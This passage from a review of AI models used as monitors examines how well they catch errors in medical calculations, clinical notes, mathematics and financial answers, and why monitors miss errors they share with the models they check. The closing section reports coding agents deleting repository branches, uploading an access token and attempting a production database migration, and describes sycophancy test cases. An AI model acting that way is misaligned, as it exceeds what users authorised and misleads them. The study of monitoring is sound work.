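| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.0% | 94.7% | 42.0% | 92.0% | 36.0% | 2% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.7% | 83.3% | 4.7% | 96.7% | 24.7% | 15% | 4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.8% | 96.0% | 67.3% | 90.0% | 84.7% | 1% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.5% | 82.0% | 5.3% | 96.0% | 38.7% | 13% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.3% | 69.3% | 60.7% | 95.3% | 71.3% | 1% | 1% |

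The first five models caught at least 96.7% of the errors in both formats, with false alarms on at most 4% of correct calculations. (Fable 5.1's own score is low mainly because 26 of its 300 responses were blocked by its provider's filter or broke off before an answer. It solved 98.5% of the problems that it completed.)

Most of the planted errors (55%) changed the final result by more than 20%, so Nusrat also tried a rule that does no calculation. It flags any result outside the range that covers the middle 95% of correct results for that type of problem. This rule caught 37% of the errors and falsely flagged 5% of correct results. A monitor that caught 40% at the same false-alarm rate would therefore have shown almost no ability to check the work.

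Out of 10,000 calculations with 100 errors, Opus 5.5 would flag about 99 of the errors from the result alone, but also 396 correct calculations, so only 20% of its flags would be right. The entries of 100% come from tests with no false alarms, but 150 correct calculations are too few to establish 100% precision. GPT-6.1 Sol's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.4%, and its precision as low as 28%. Even a monitor that catches every error would have to check about 300 correct calculations without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that at least half of its flags would be right.

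Six of the seven weaker models raised more false alarms when they saw only the result, and for four of them the increase was statistically significant. Some of them also caught more errors this way, but mostly because they flagged more results overall. A model that sees only the result has to redo the calculation, so its own mistakes become false alarms, as in Gorbett and Jana's method of solving each problem again. Nusrat simulated a monitor that does this, using each model's own answers to the same problems. For five of the seven models, the simulated false-alarm rate was within 2.7 percentage points of the real one. The other two, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Large 3, flagged far more correct results than their own mistakes would explain.

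These false alarms could do more harm than wasting a physicist's time. In the result-only test, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and gpt-oss-120b raised 71 in total, each with a wrong "correction".

### Which errors the weaker monitors miss

The overall rates combine very different kinds of error. The table compares these kinds using pooled results from GPT-6 Luna, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. These models are the most informative for this comparison because they missed a fair number of errors on worksheets but raised few false alarms.

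| Kind of error | Number planted | Detection, worksheet | Detection, result only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted factor | 44 | 77% | 98% |
| Wrong formula or quantity | 58 | 80% | 91% |
| Wrong unit | 14 | 95% | 100% |
| Arithmetic slip | 34 | 99% | 99% |
| (False alarms on correct work) | | 4% | 25% |

A monitor can spot an arithmetic error by reading the worksheet. When the worksheet leaves out a factor, each remaining line can still follow correctly from the one before, so the monitor has to know that something is missing. A monitor that sees only the result can't be misled by the worksheet and has to do the calculation itself, but in this setup these three models also flagged a quarter of correct results.

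Nusrat followed up with a test of a single omission. In these problems, the protocol specifies the beam's output at a point slightly farther from the radiation source than the point being treated. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so the treated point receives more than the specified output and the machine should run for less time. Leaving out this correction makes the machine setting 3.0% to 6.5% too high. Six models did the calculation themselves for 20 sets of inputs and also checked correct and faulty versions of a colleague's work.

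| Model | Own calculation correct | Faulty worksheets caught | Faulty results caught | Correct results flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 of 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 of 20 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 of 20 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 20 | 3 | 0 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 17 of 20 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 of 20 | 2 | 12 | 18 |

When shown only the result, Sonnet 5.5 caught 98.7% of errors in the main test but none in this one. It consistently left out the correction in its own calculations, so it accepted every faulty result and objected to 19 of the 20 correct ones. The main test was unlikely to reveal this problem because only one of its 150 planted errors was this omission.

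Models that could do the calculation themselves didn't always catch the error in a colleague's work. Luna applied the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations but accepted 16 of the 20 worksheets that left it out. Opus 5.5 solved all 20 problems and still accepted six faulty results. It also flagged six correct results, and in five of those cases it proposed the value without the correction, so it made the error even when the colleague's number was right. In the main test, it had left the correction out of only one of its own 20 calculations of this type, so something about the checking task seems to have made it drop the step more often.

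Nusrat chose this omission after seeing the main results, so the test shows that such blind spots exist but not how common they are. The test had only 20 cases, so the 95% interval for Opus's detection rate is wide, from about 48% to 85%. No practising physicist has yet attempted the problems or reviewed the answers, although Nusrat reported faults in some of the shielding questions.

### Pairs of clinical notes

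A calculation has a definite answer, but a clinical note can describe an unusual decision that is still reasonable. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) tested 15 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. The notes come in pairs that differ by one sentence. For example, one version might name the right bacterium as the cause of an infection and the other a wrong one. The monitor reads each note separately and classifies it as containing an error or not.

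There are four possible outcomes for a pair. The monitor can get both notes right, flag both, clear both, or get them backwards by flagging the correct note and clearing the faulty one. The both-correct rate is the share of pairs in the first group. A correct verdict on both notes requires catching the error and clearing the good note, so the rate can't exceed the share of pairs in which the monitor does either one:

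both-correct rate ≤ min(D, 1 − F)

Specificity in medical papers is 1 − F. A monitor that flags every note has D = 1 and F = 1, so its both-correct rate is zero.

Its F1 score, however, looks respectable. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, and when half of the notes contain an error it works out as

F1 = 2D/(1 + D + F)

Flagging every note gives an F1 of 2/3 when half of the notes contain an error. A monitor that catches half of the errors with no false alarms gets the same score, although it would be far more useful. F1 doesn't count the error-free notes that a monitor correctly clears, so flagging all of them lowers the score only a little. The score for flagging everything also rises with the error rate π, as 2π/(1 + π). On the Japanese set, where 64% of the notes contain an error, it is 0.78.

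Several of the models came close to flagging every note. Gemma 3 4B flagged 98% of the notes in one English set, and Mistral 7B flagged 93% to 96% of the notes in three of the four sets. On MS-Test, the largest English set, the three models with the highest F1 scores were the least useful monitors, because they had the three lowest both-correct rates, between 4.5% and 5.9%.

Averaged over the four sets, 13 of the 15 models had a both-correct rate below 25%, which is what one would get by flipping a coin for each note. Zhang and Beheshti describe this as falling below random pairwise discrimination, but for the better models the comparison is too harsh. A coin flip also gets 25% of pairs backwards. The share of pairs that a monitor gets backwards follows from the other rates, because pairs in which it flags both notes add equally to D and F and cancel out:

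both-correct rate − backwards rate = D − F

The last column below uses this formula. The figures are approximate because the published averages for D and F include some notes without a partner and count shared notes differently.

| Model | Detection | False alarms | Both correct | Backwards (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 69% | 49% | 28% | 7% |
| UltraMedical 70B | 47% | 27% | 26% | 5% |
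| MedGemma 27B | 61% | 44% | 23% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 79% | 10% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 89% | 7% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94% | 93% | 5% | 3% |

MedGemma's both-correct rate is below 25%, but when it gave the two notes different verdicts, it was right about four times out of five. Mistral was right only about half the time in such cases, so it was guessing. A good monitor can also score below 25% if its threshold is strict. The monitor with an AUROC of 0.86 in the worked example on flag rates would catch only about 20% of errors at a 1% false-alarm rate, so its both-correct rate couldn't be above 20%.

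In all 60 of the study's combinations of model and test set, the both-correct rate was lower than D × (1 − F), the rate expected if the verdicts on the two notes were independent. This is unsurprising, since the notes share all but one sentence. It also isn't evidence of worse discrimination. The both-correct rate minus the backwards rate equals D − F, so for given values of D and F, a lower both-correct rate comes with an equally lower backwards rate. The both-correct rate is therefore most useful next to the backwards rate.

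The models would still make poor monitors in practice. Even Qwen 3 32B, the best of the 15 by this measure, raised false alarms on about half of the correct notes. Zhang and Beheshti also ran one commercial model, GPT-5 mini, on MS-Test, where it judged both notes correctly in 42.3% of pairs, compared with 24.3% for the best open model. Its balanced accuracy of 0.69 implies that it misjudged both notes in only about 4% of pairs. Yet its F1 was 0.66, slightly lower than the 0.685 that flagging every note in that set would give.

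Flag rates also changed with the language and the prompt. Qwen 3 8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones. A second prompt told the models to prefer "no error" when the evidence was unclear. With this prompt, seven of the 15 models went from flagging more than 60% of notes to fewer than 40% on at least one test set. A comparison of detection rates between languages would largely measure these shifts in flag rate.

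When models flagged both notes of a pair in MS-Test, they quoted the planted error as evidence in 70% of cases on average, whereas a sentence picked at random would be the error 12.6% of the time. Zhang and Beheshti conclude that the models can find the relevant sentence but can't judge whether it is correct. A simpler explanation, which they partly acknowledge, is that the altered sentence usually states the diagnosis or treatment, so models may quote it even if they haven't noticed anything wrong. In 38% of these pairs, the models also quoted the corresponding sentence from the correct note as evidence of an error.

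### What kinds of error the notes contain

MS-Test comes from MEDEC, a collection of 3,848 clinical texts, about half of which contain a planted error. Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025) report in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* that about 45% to 50% of its errors are in managing the patient, 30% to 35% are wrong diagnoses, and 15% to 20% are in treatment or medication. Fewer than 5% name the wrong organism as the cause of a disease.

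The overall detection rate on this collection therefore depends mostly on errors in management and diagnosis. A monitor could miss every wrong organism and its overall rate would fall by less than five percentage points. MS-Test has 311 errors, so if it follows the same proportions, it contains at most about 15 wrong organisms. A monitor that caught ten of those 15 would have a detection rate of 67%, with a 95% interval from about 42% to 85%. That interval is too wide to show whether wrong organisms are easier or harder to find than other errors.

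The "notes" in MS-Test also resemble exam questions, because that part of MEDEC consists of scenarios in the style of MedQA. Only the smaller part, 488 texts, comes from real patient notes with identifying details removed.

Ahmed and colleagues tested nine commercial models on MEDEC, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With instructions alone, the models often missed unusual errors and errors in text full of abbreviations. Adding ten randomly chosen examples to the prompt increased both detection and false alarms, much as a lower threshold would. Choosing the ten training examples most similar to each note reduced false alarms by about 15% and made the models 5% to 10% better at finding the sentence with the error. Doctors' shorthand may therefore be a separate difficulty that a test built only from exam scenarios would largely miss.

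### Whether medicine is hard to monitor

Much of the apparent gap between medical calculations, where current models seem nearly perfect, and clinical notes, where they seem close to guessing, may come from the choice of models. The calculation study tested the strongest models of late 2026, while the notes study tested mostly small open models. Gemma 3 27B, the only model in both studies, did about equally badly at checking calculation worksheets and notes. It caught 69% of errors in worksheets with 61% false alarms, and 85% of errors in notes with 79% false alarms. Its d′ was about 0.2 in both cases, barely better than guessing. It did better when it saw only the result of a calculation, with a d′ of 1.1.

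The exam study can't supply the missing comparison, because its monitor checked for outside influence, not mistakes. None of these studies ran its monitors on similar material from outside medicine, so they can't show that medical outputs are harder to monitor than legal or engineering ones. Several of the problems they found could easily occur in other fields. For example, an engineer's worksheet can omit a factor, and a misleading sentence can influence an answer about history without the response showing any sign of it.

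A useful first step would be to run the five best calculation checkers on the paired notes, with enough correct notes to set the same false-alarm rate for each model. If the checkers still missed many errors, the next step would be to test them on pairs of non-medical documents that also differ by one sentence. Experts would have to confirm that the planted errors in the two sets were equally serious and clear, since otherwise any gap in detection rates could reflect how subtle the errors were.

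## How the answering model and the monitor change detection

The gap in detection rates between medical calculations and clinical notes may come mostly from the models that each study tested. Separating the effect of the models from that of the task requires an experiment in which many models check each other's answers to the same questions. Zhou and colleagues ran such an experiment with GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, using all 15 as both answering models and monitors.

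### Fifteen models in both roles

The questions came from 12 benchmarks: 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level multiple-choice questions and 901 questions that test reasoning in ordinary language. The procedure had four steps:

1. Each model answered every question 64 times. Its share of correct answers, averaged over the questions, measures its ability.
2. The share of correct answers across all 15 models measures how easy a question is.
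3. From each set of 64 answers, the experimenters drew eight, with four right and four wrong where possible.
4. Every monitor read the question and one answer, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. It never saw the answer key.

### Harder problems raise false alarms

When Zhou and colleagues divided the questions into four groups by difficulty, the false-alarm rate rose steadily from the easiest group to the hardest. This happened in every model family and for all three kinds of question. The detection rate showed no consistent trend.

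This is probably because monitors often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one of each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags end up identical with probability 1/3, because two of the six balls in Bob's bag have the colour that Alice gave away. GPT-4o calculated 1/5, so it rejected a correct solution.

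To see how common this is, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini look for such mistakes in GPT-4o's explanations. It found them in 39.1% of the false alarms on hard problems. Some of the remaining false alarms may be sensible objections to a false step, since the labels depend only on the final answer, and solutions that reach the right answer by luck are probably more common on hard problems.

Wrong answer keys could produce the same pattern. If a key is wrong, nearly every model "fails" the question, so it looks very hard, and a good monitor will reject the few answers that match the key. But Zhou and colleagues also tried a measure of difficulty that doesn't use the key. They had Qwen2.5 3B answer each question eight times and calculated

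difficulty = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 8

where pⱼ is the share of the eight attempts that gave the j-th distinct answer. The result is 0 if all eight agree and 1 if all eight differ. If four agree and the other four all differ, it is 0.67. False alarms rose with this measure too, so wrong keys are unlikely to be the main cause.

The same mechanism, a monitor's own mistakes turning into false alarms, appeared in much newer models in Nusrat's test of medical calculations.

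### Stronger answering models make errors that are harder to catch

Weak models get easy questions wrong, while strong models mostly get hard ones wrong, so comparing all their errors would mix the effect of question difficulty with that of model strength. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept only the questions on which every model had given at least one wrong answer, and drew one wrong answer per model. Detection fell as the answering model got stronger, for nearly every monitor and all three kinds of question. For example, as a monitor, Qwen2.5 72B caught 68% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors in mathematics but only 17% of Qwen3 32B's.

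Weak models make many errors that a monitor can notice without solving the problem. One problem asks for the probability that two numbers, drawn at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. Llama 3.1 8B correctly stated that the sum is odd when exactly one of the numbers is 2. It then added the probability of that case to the probability of an even sum and concluded that the sum is always even. GPT-4.1 mini searched 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic slips and missing conclusions, and found fewer of them in answers from stronger models.

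Strong models more often make one mistake and then reason consistently from it. In an olympiad solution from the benchmark by Pandit and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated two polynomials as identical after showing that they were equal at a single point. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly good open monitor, accepted the step.

The fall in detection rate from 68% to 17% may still exaggerate how much harder the errors are to recognise. False alarms also fell as answering models got stronger, so the monitors were accepting more answers, both correct and incorrect, as they would with a higher threshold for flagging. If Qwen2.5 72B's false-alarm rate fell from 20% to 2% over the same range, its d′ would have fallen only from 1.3 to 1.1. If the false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 2% instead, d′ would have fallen from 2.1 to 1.1, and the monitor would have become much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect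 ones.

Schirmer and colleagues held the false-alarm limit fixed, and their monitor caught nearly as large a share of Claude Haiku 4.5's errors on MATH as it did of the much weaker Mistral 7B's. The result covers only one monitor and two answering models, but it suggests that recalibrating the threshold for each answering model can recover much of the lost detection. Someone who upgrades the answering model without changing the monitor's prompt should expect a larger drop.

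Stronger models' errors aren't always harder to catch. Pandit and colleagues collected olympiad solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, then used the same three models as monitors. All three caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors most easily, as expected, since only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct. But Gemini's errors were the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 produced more correct solutions. Phi-3-Mini also went against the trend on the LSAT puzzles, catching far more of Kimi-K2's errors than of the much smaller Gemma 3 12B's.

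### What is left after discarding flagged answers

A common use of a monitor is to generate several answers and discard the flagged ones. The gain is the rise in accuracy among the answers that remain:

gain = π − π(1 − D)/(1 − f) = π(1 − π)(D − F)/(1 − f)

If a monitor flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, discarding the flagged answers raises accuracy by 25 percentage points when half of the answers are wrong, but by only 6 points when a tenth are. A strong answering model would therefore benefit less from a monitor even if its errors were just as easy to catch. Its errors are also harder to catch, which reduces the gain further.

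Zhou and colleagues found that monitoring helped weak to medium answering models most. On 181 moderately easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma 2 9B, but only 2.5 points more accurate when GPT-4o filtered the answers of both. Monitoring can also require fewer tokens from the stronger model than having it answer. On the same problems, the small Qwen3 4B reached 95.4% accuracy with GPT-4o as its monitor, while GPT-4o answering alone reached 95.2%. GPT-4o wrote an average of 193 tokens as a monitor and 482 when it solved the problem. However, Qwen3 4B already reached 93.8% without a monitor, so monitoring could improve its accuracy only slightly.

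### How much the monitor's own ability helps

Over all the questions together, balanced accuracy rises almost in a straight line with the monitor's ability to solve them. Zhou and colleagues then looked at narrower ranges of difficulty, and the line held only in the middle:

- On hard problems, which the 15 models solved 10% to 30% of the time, better solvers were hardly better monitors. Balanced accuracy in mathematics levelled off at about 0.65, and for the other two kinds of question it was flat throughout.
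- On medium problems (40% to 50% solved), the relation was close to linear, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On easy problems (80% to 90% solved), balanced accuracy rose slowly until the monitor could solve about 90% of them, and then steeply.

Although the correlation is high, a large gain in solving ability can bring only a small gain in monitoring. On medium-difficulty mathematics problems, Qwen3 32B solved about 80% and had a balanced accuracy of 0.75, while a model that solved about half had 0.70. On one group of hard problems, Qwen3 32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5 72B about 40%, and both scored around 0.7 as monitors. On easy problems, Qwen2.5 7B could solve nearly everything that Qwen3 32B could, but its balanced accuracy was about 0.1 lower, so it could solve a problem without being able to spot a subtle flaw in another model's answer.

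Some monitors did worse than guessing on hard questions about reasoning in ordinary language. This can happen when a question has few options and the monitor checks an answer by comparing it with its own. Suppose there are three options and the monitor always picks a wrong one. It rejects every right answer, and it catches a wrong answer only when the answering model chose the other wrong option. That happens half the time, so the monitor's balanced accuracy is 0.25. With k options and unrelated mistakes, comparing answers is worse than guessing whenever the monitor solves fewer than 1 in k of the questions. On a problem with a free-form answer, the same monitor would flag nearly everything and score about 0.5.

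These results show that it is risky to pay for a larger monitor without testing it. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5 7B and found that both gave similarly small gains, of about 10 points or less, on very easy problems, very hard problems and answers from strong models. On the language questions, Qwen2.5 7B caught more of the strongest answering model's errors than GPT-4o did, though both caught fewer than half. A simple way to choose between two monitors is to run both on some labelled answers. In the mathematics experiments, balanced accuracy on one half of the problems was a good guide to which monitor was worth its cost on the other half.

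### Monitors that reason at length

The results so far come from models that write a fairly short explanation before the verdict. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of the work with the "thinking" versions of Qwen3 8B and 32B, which reason at length first. False alarms still rose with difficulty, and stronger answering models still made errors that were harder to catch, but detection now also improved as problems got easier. Two other prompts and a model with 235 billion parameters gave the same two main results in mathematics. The analysis of monitor ability did not include the thinking models, so the plateau on hard problems may not apply to them.

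Longer reasoning does help on the much harder olympiad solutions. When Pandit and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120b from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest, its Balanced F1 for single steps rose from 61% to 75%. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick checks by the smaller gpt-oss-20b barely improved on a single quick check. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking a proof is sequential work, so spending more time on each step helps more than repeating quick checks. Repeated checks by one model also tend to miss the same errors, which voting can't correct.

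### Whether a monitor must be able to solve the task

One view on how to pick a monitor is that a model that can't do a task can't judge it either. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) argues in this direction. According to a summary by Zhou and colleagues, it found that a judge's performance changes significantly with whether it can answer the question itself. The case for this view is strongest when the error is an omission or a false fact, because nothing in the text reveals it. For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 left a correction out of its own radiotherapy calculations and then accepted every result from a colleague who had left out the same correction.

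The olympiad benchmark seems to support this view. Pandit and colleagues found that the ranking of monitors roughly followed their ability to solve very hard mathematics, and suggested that some solving ability may be a prerequisite for checking. Their balanced accuracy and Balanced F1 together give approximate rates for single steps:

| Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
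| GPT-5 | 79% | 5.7% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 11.8% | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 5.5% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 2.5% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 1.8% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 1.6% | 0.9 |

The monitors' detection rates differed more than their ability to tell false steps from correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 44% of the false steps and Gemini caught 79%, but their d′ values are close because Gemini also flagged far more correct steps. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B missed nearly all the false steps and were much worse at telling the two apart. They still had some ability to do so, and a stricter prompt might have helped them catch more.

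The opposite view is that checking is easier than solving. Phi-3-Mini successfully detected planted errors in MATH problems that it mostly couldn't solve, which is good evidence for this view.

Pandit and colleagues also compared, for each olympiad problem, the share of a model's own steps that were correct with the share of those steps that the same model judged correctly. The second share was almost always higher, which they take as a sign that monitors need not be as powerful as the models they check. But a monitor could match the first share without checking anything. If it approved every step, it would agree with the experts on exactly the steps that were correct. Across the whole benchmark, that would give 58% agreement. GPT-4.1, which missed 86% of the false steps, would still get about 63%.

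The two views mostly apply to different errors. When a mistake is visible in the solution, such as a sum that doesn't add up, a monitor can find it without knowing how to reach the answer. When the solution omits something or relies on a false fact, the monitor needs knowledge that the solution doesn't contain, and a model that can't solve the problem usually doesn't have it. Strong answering models make fewer visible mistakes, so the monitor's knowledge should matter more as the answering model improves.

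A monitor can know how to solve a task and still miss errors in another model's answer. GPT-6 Luna accepted most of the worksheets that left out a correction it usually made in its own calculations. Testing whether a model can solve the task can help rule out some monitors, but it can't replace testing how well the model checks answers.

### A monitor from another model family

Perhaps it matters less how able the monitor is than how different it is from the answering model. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 open models from seven families, on nine datasets that ranged from Sudoku to social science. They compared models checking their own answers, answers from the same family, and answers from other families. (Their "false positive rate" is the share of wrong answers that the monitor accepts, or 1 − D.)

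Monitors brought the largest gains when they checked answers from other model families and the smallest when they checked their own answers. More capable models missed more errors in their own answers and in those of other models in their family, but slightly fewer in answers from other families. Lu and colleagues suggest that models favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning.

Another, simpler explanation for the weak self-checks of reasoning models is that these models already check their work before they finish, which leaves little for a second check by the same model to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

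The comparison also favours other families for reasons unrelated to resemblance. When a strong model checks itself, the answering model is strong, but when it checks other families, the average includes weak answering models. These make more errors and more obvious ones, both of which raise the gain. A model that is right 90% of the time can't gain more than 10 points from any monitor, however independent. Lu and colleagues found that the gain shrank as the two models' answers became more alike, which is consistent with a real effect of resemblance but doesn't fully separate it from ability.

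A fairer test of whether a monitor is biased towards its own answers keeps the answers the same and changes only the monitor. In the olympiad data, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so those errors were probably hard to spot, whichever model was monitoring. Gemini's false alarms are better evidence of bias, because it flagged about 7% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 15% of those in GPT-5's.

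Gorbett and Jana's disagreement signal also came from a second model. It beat the answering model's own uncertainty on MMLU, but not on TriviaQA when the questions came without a supporting text. A signal from a second model therefore often helps, but not on every task.

In the data from Lu and colleagues, more able models were also better at checking other families, so a sensible first choice is an able monitor from a different family. These results do not show that a weak monitor from a different family is better than a strong one from the same family. A label such as "different family" is also a rough guide, because Lu and colleagues count the base and post-trained versions of the same model as two families, although they share most of their training.

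### Measuring which errors two models share

Similarity can be measured directly from the mistakes that two models make. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a score for multiple-choice questions. It corrects for the fact that two accurate models agree often even if they have nothing in common:

observed agreement = average over questions of Σₒ p₁(o) p₂(o)

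chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

similarity = (observed − chance)/(1 − chance)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities the two models give to option o, a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities they give to the right option, and k is the number of options. A score of 0 means the models agree only as often as two unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree.

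Suppose two models each answer 100 four-option questions with full confidence, and each gets 20 wrong. Both are wrong on 10 questions, and they pick the same wrong letter on 8 of those. Both are right on 70, so they agree on 78. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653, and the similarity is 0.37.

If one of these models monitors the other by comparing answers, it misses the 8 shared mistakes and catches the other 12, a detection rate of 60%. An unrelated model would catch about 93%. The false-alarm rate is 12.5%, compared with 20% for an unrelated model, because the two models more often get the same questions right. Balanced accuracy still falls from 0.87 to 0.74.

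Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers by 39 models to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They measured the models' similarity on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Judges accepted more answers from models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because similar models also tend to be accurate. After controlling for accuracy, the nine correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, and all remained statistically significant.

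These acceptance rates don't directly measure how many errors the judges missed, but one example allows a rough estimate. Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5 7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 51%. If their free-text accuracies were the same as their multiple-choice accuracies, and the judge wrongly flagged 10% of each model's correct answers, it caught about 42% of Qwen2.5 7B's errors and 57% of Llama 3.1 70B's. Similarity to the judge may not explain the whole gap, because nobody can yet make a model less similar to a judge without also changing how good it is.

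Choosing a monitor from another developer may offer less protection in future. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with similarly accurate models from other developers. More accurate models had more overlap in their mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the overlap still needs to be measured in current models.

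### Errors that repeat in every sample

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer to the same question. Larger models make fewer errors that vary between attempts, but no fewer self-consistent ones. Methods that flag disagreement between repeated answers can't detect self-consistent errors, and other signals from the answering model alone also did poorly in the study.

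A second model often doesn't share them. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. The study therefore proposes a cross-model probe:

1. The answering model writes an answer.
2. A second model reads the question and the answer, and the experimenter records its activations.
3. A probe trained on those activations estimates whether the answer is wrong, and supplements the usual probe on the answering model's own activations.

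Adding the second model considerably improved the detection of self-consistent errors, both on the kind of data used for training and on other data. Even second models with about 3 billion parameters helped. A model that small rarely has more knowledge than a large answering model, so this is some of the best evidence that a different model can help without being more capable. However, the method required labelled examples to train the probe, and the same small model might do much worse if simply asked for a verdict.

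### What a monitor can read when the answer looks confident

Without a second model, a monitor has to rely on the answering model's output or its activations. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) compared the two on FinQA, a set of about 6,100 questions that require calculations from company filings. Three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters answered each question once. Each model then answered the questions it had got wrong, and a sample of those it had got right, eight more times. Wang called an answer confident if all eight repeats agreed with it. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong.

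The output signals were the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote and the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct. Wang also trained a classifier to combine them. One probe used the model's activations while it wrote the answer, and another used those from just before it began, when it had read only the question and the filing. Each method flagged the 20% of all answers it scored as most suspicious, without using the eight repeats.

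| Answering model | Error rate | Confident errors, share of all answers | Caught by "True" probability | Caught by combined output signals | Caught by probe before the answer | Caught by probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 30.1% | 19% | 23% | 25% | 38% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.9% | 5% | 7% | 11% | 30% | 26% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.9% | 14% | 22% | 22% | 34% | 33% |

Random flagging would catch 20% of the confident errors at this flag rate. The output signals were hardly better than chance for Qwen3 and Gemma, and clearly worse than chance for Llama. Most of Llama's answers were low-confidence, and those used up nearly all the flags. The probes did better for all three models but still missed at least 60% of the confident errors.

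The probe's advantage over the combined output signals is smaller when all errors are counted. The probe on the answer caught 45% of Qwen3's errors and 44% of Gemma's, while the combined signals caught 38% of each. For Llama, both caught 38%. The models' error rates cap detection at 66% for Qwen3, 63% for Gemma and 50% for Llama, so the probe reached about 70% of the maximum for the first two and 76% for Llama.

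A probe applied before the answer did about as well as one applied after it. Reading the answer as well raised AUROC on confident answers by 0.04 for Qwen3 and Gemma and by almost nothing for Llama. Much of the signal must therefore come from the question and the filing, perhaps because the model tends to get certain kinds of calculation wrong. In a pilot on all answers, a probe on an untrained copy of Qwen3, with random weights, reached an AUROC of 0.63 from surface features of the text. The trained models' probes reached 0.70 to 0.77 on confident answers, which is modest against that baseline.

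The probes outperformed the combined output signals most clearly on calculation errors, where the model found the right figures in the filing but combined them wrongly or made an arithmetic mistake. For confident errors of this kind, AUROC was 0.70 to 0.74 with a probe and 0.50 to 0.56 with the combined output signals. The probes' lead was smaller when the model picked the wrong figure.

A probe of this kind needs retraining for each task. Moving it between FinQA and a second financial dataset, TAT-QA, lowered its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, usually leaving it below the output signals. Gulati and Wunder's probes similarly fell behind the judge when moved between GSM8K and MATH. On TAT-QA itself, there were too few confident errors to establish an advantage.

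Wang didn't test a monitor that reads the written answer, so it is unknown how many of these errors a second model would catch. A wrong sign or a wrong operation is often visible in the working, and a capable monitor from another family might find many of them without training. If the answering model is only available through a commercial service, the operator can't access its activations, but could run an open model over its answers and train a probe on the open model's activations.

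## Unsafe outputs: detection where there is no answer key

An answer key or an expert's correction could identify most of the errors discussed so far, but whether an output is unsafe depends on a policy and often on what the user wanted. Anthropic's engineering blog lists incidents in which coding agents deleted remote branches of a repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to run a migration on a production database. Deleting a branch is routine when someone has asked for it, so the monitor has to judge what the user authorised as well as what the agent did.

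Unsafe outputs also vary in severity, from a leaked test password to a deleted customer database. They are rare in ordinary use, so most detection tests rely on constructed examples, and most flags can be wrong even when the false-alarm rate is low.

### Three kinds of misbehaviour

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 models as monitors on 1,505 cases of misbehaviour, each matched with a harmless response to the same task. The cases fall into three categories:

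- Safety and permission violations (586 cases). Most are insecure programs, paired with a secure version of the same program. The others are replies to harmful requests, paired with the reply that human raters preferred.
- Sycophancy and bias (481 cases). The prompt hints at a wrong answer, for example by mentioning that a colleague believes it, and the model abandons the correct answer that it gives without the hint.
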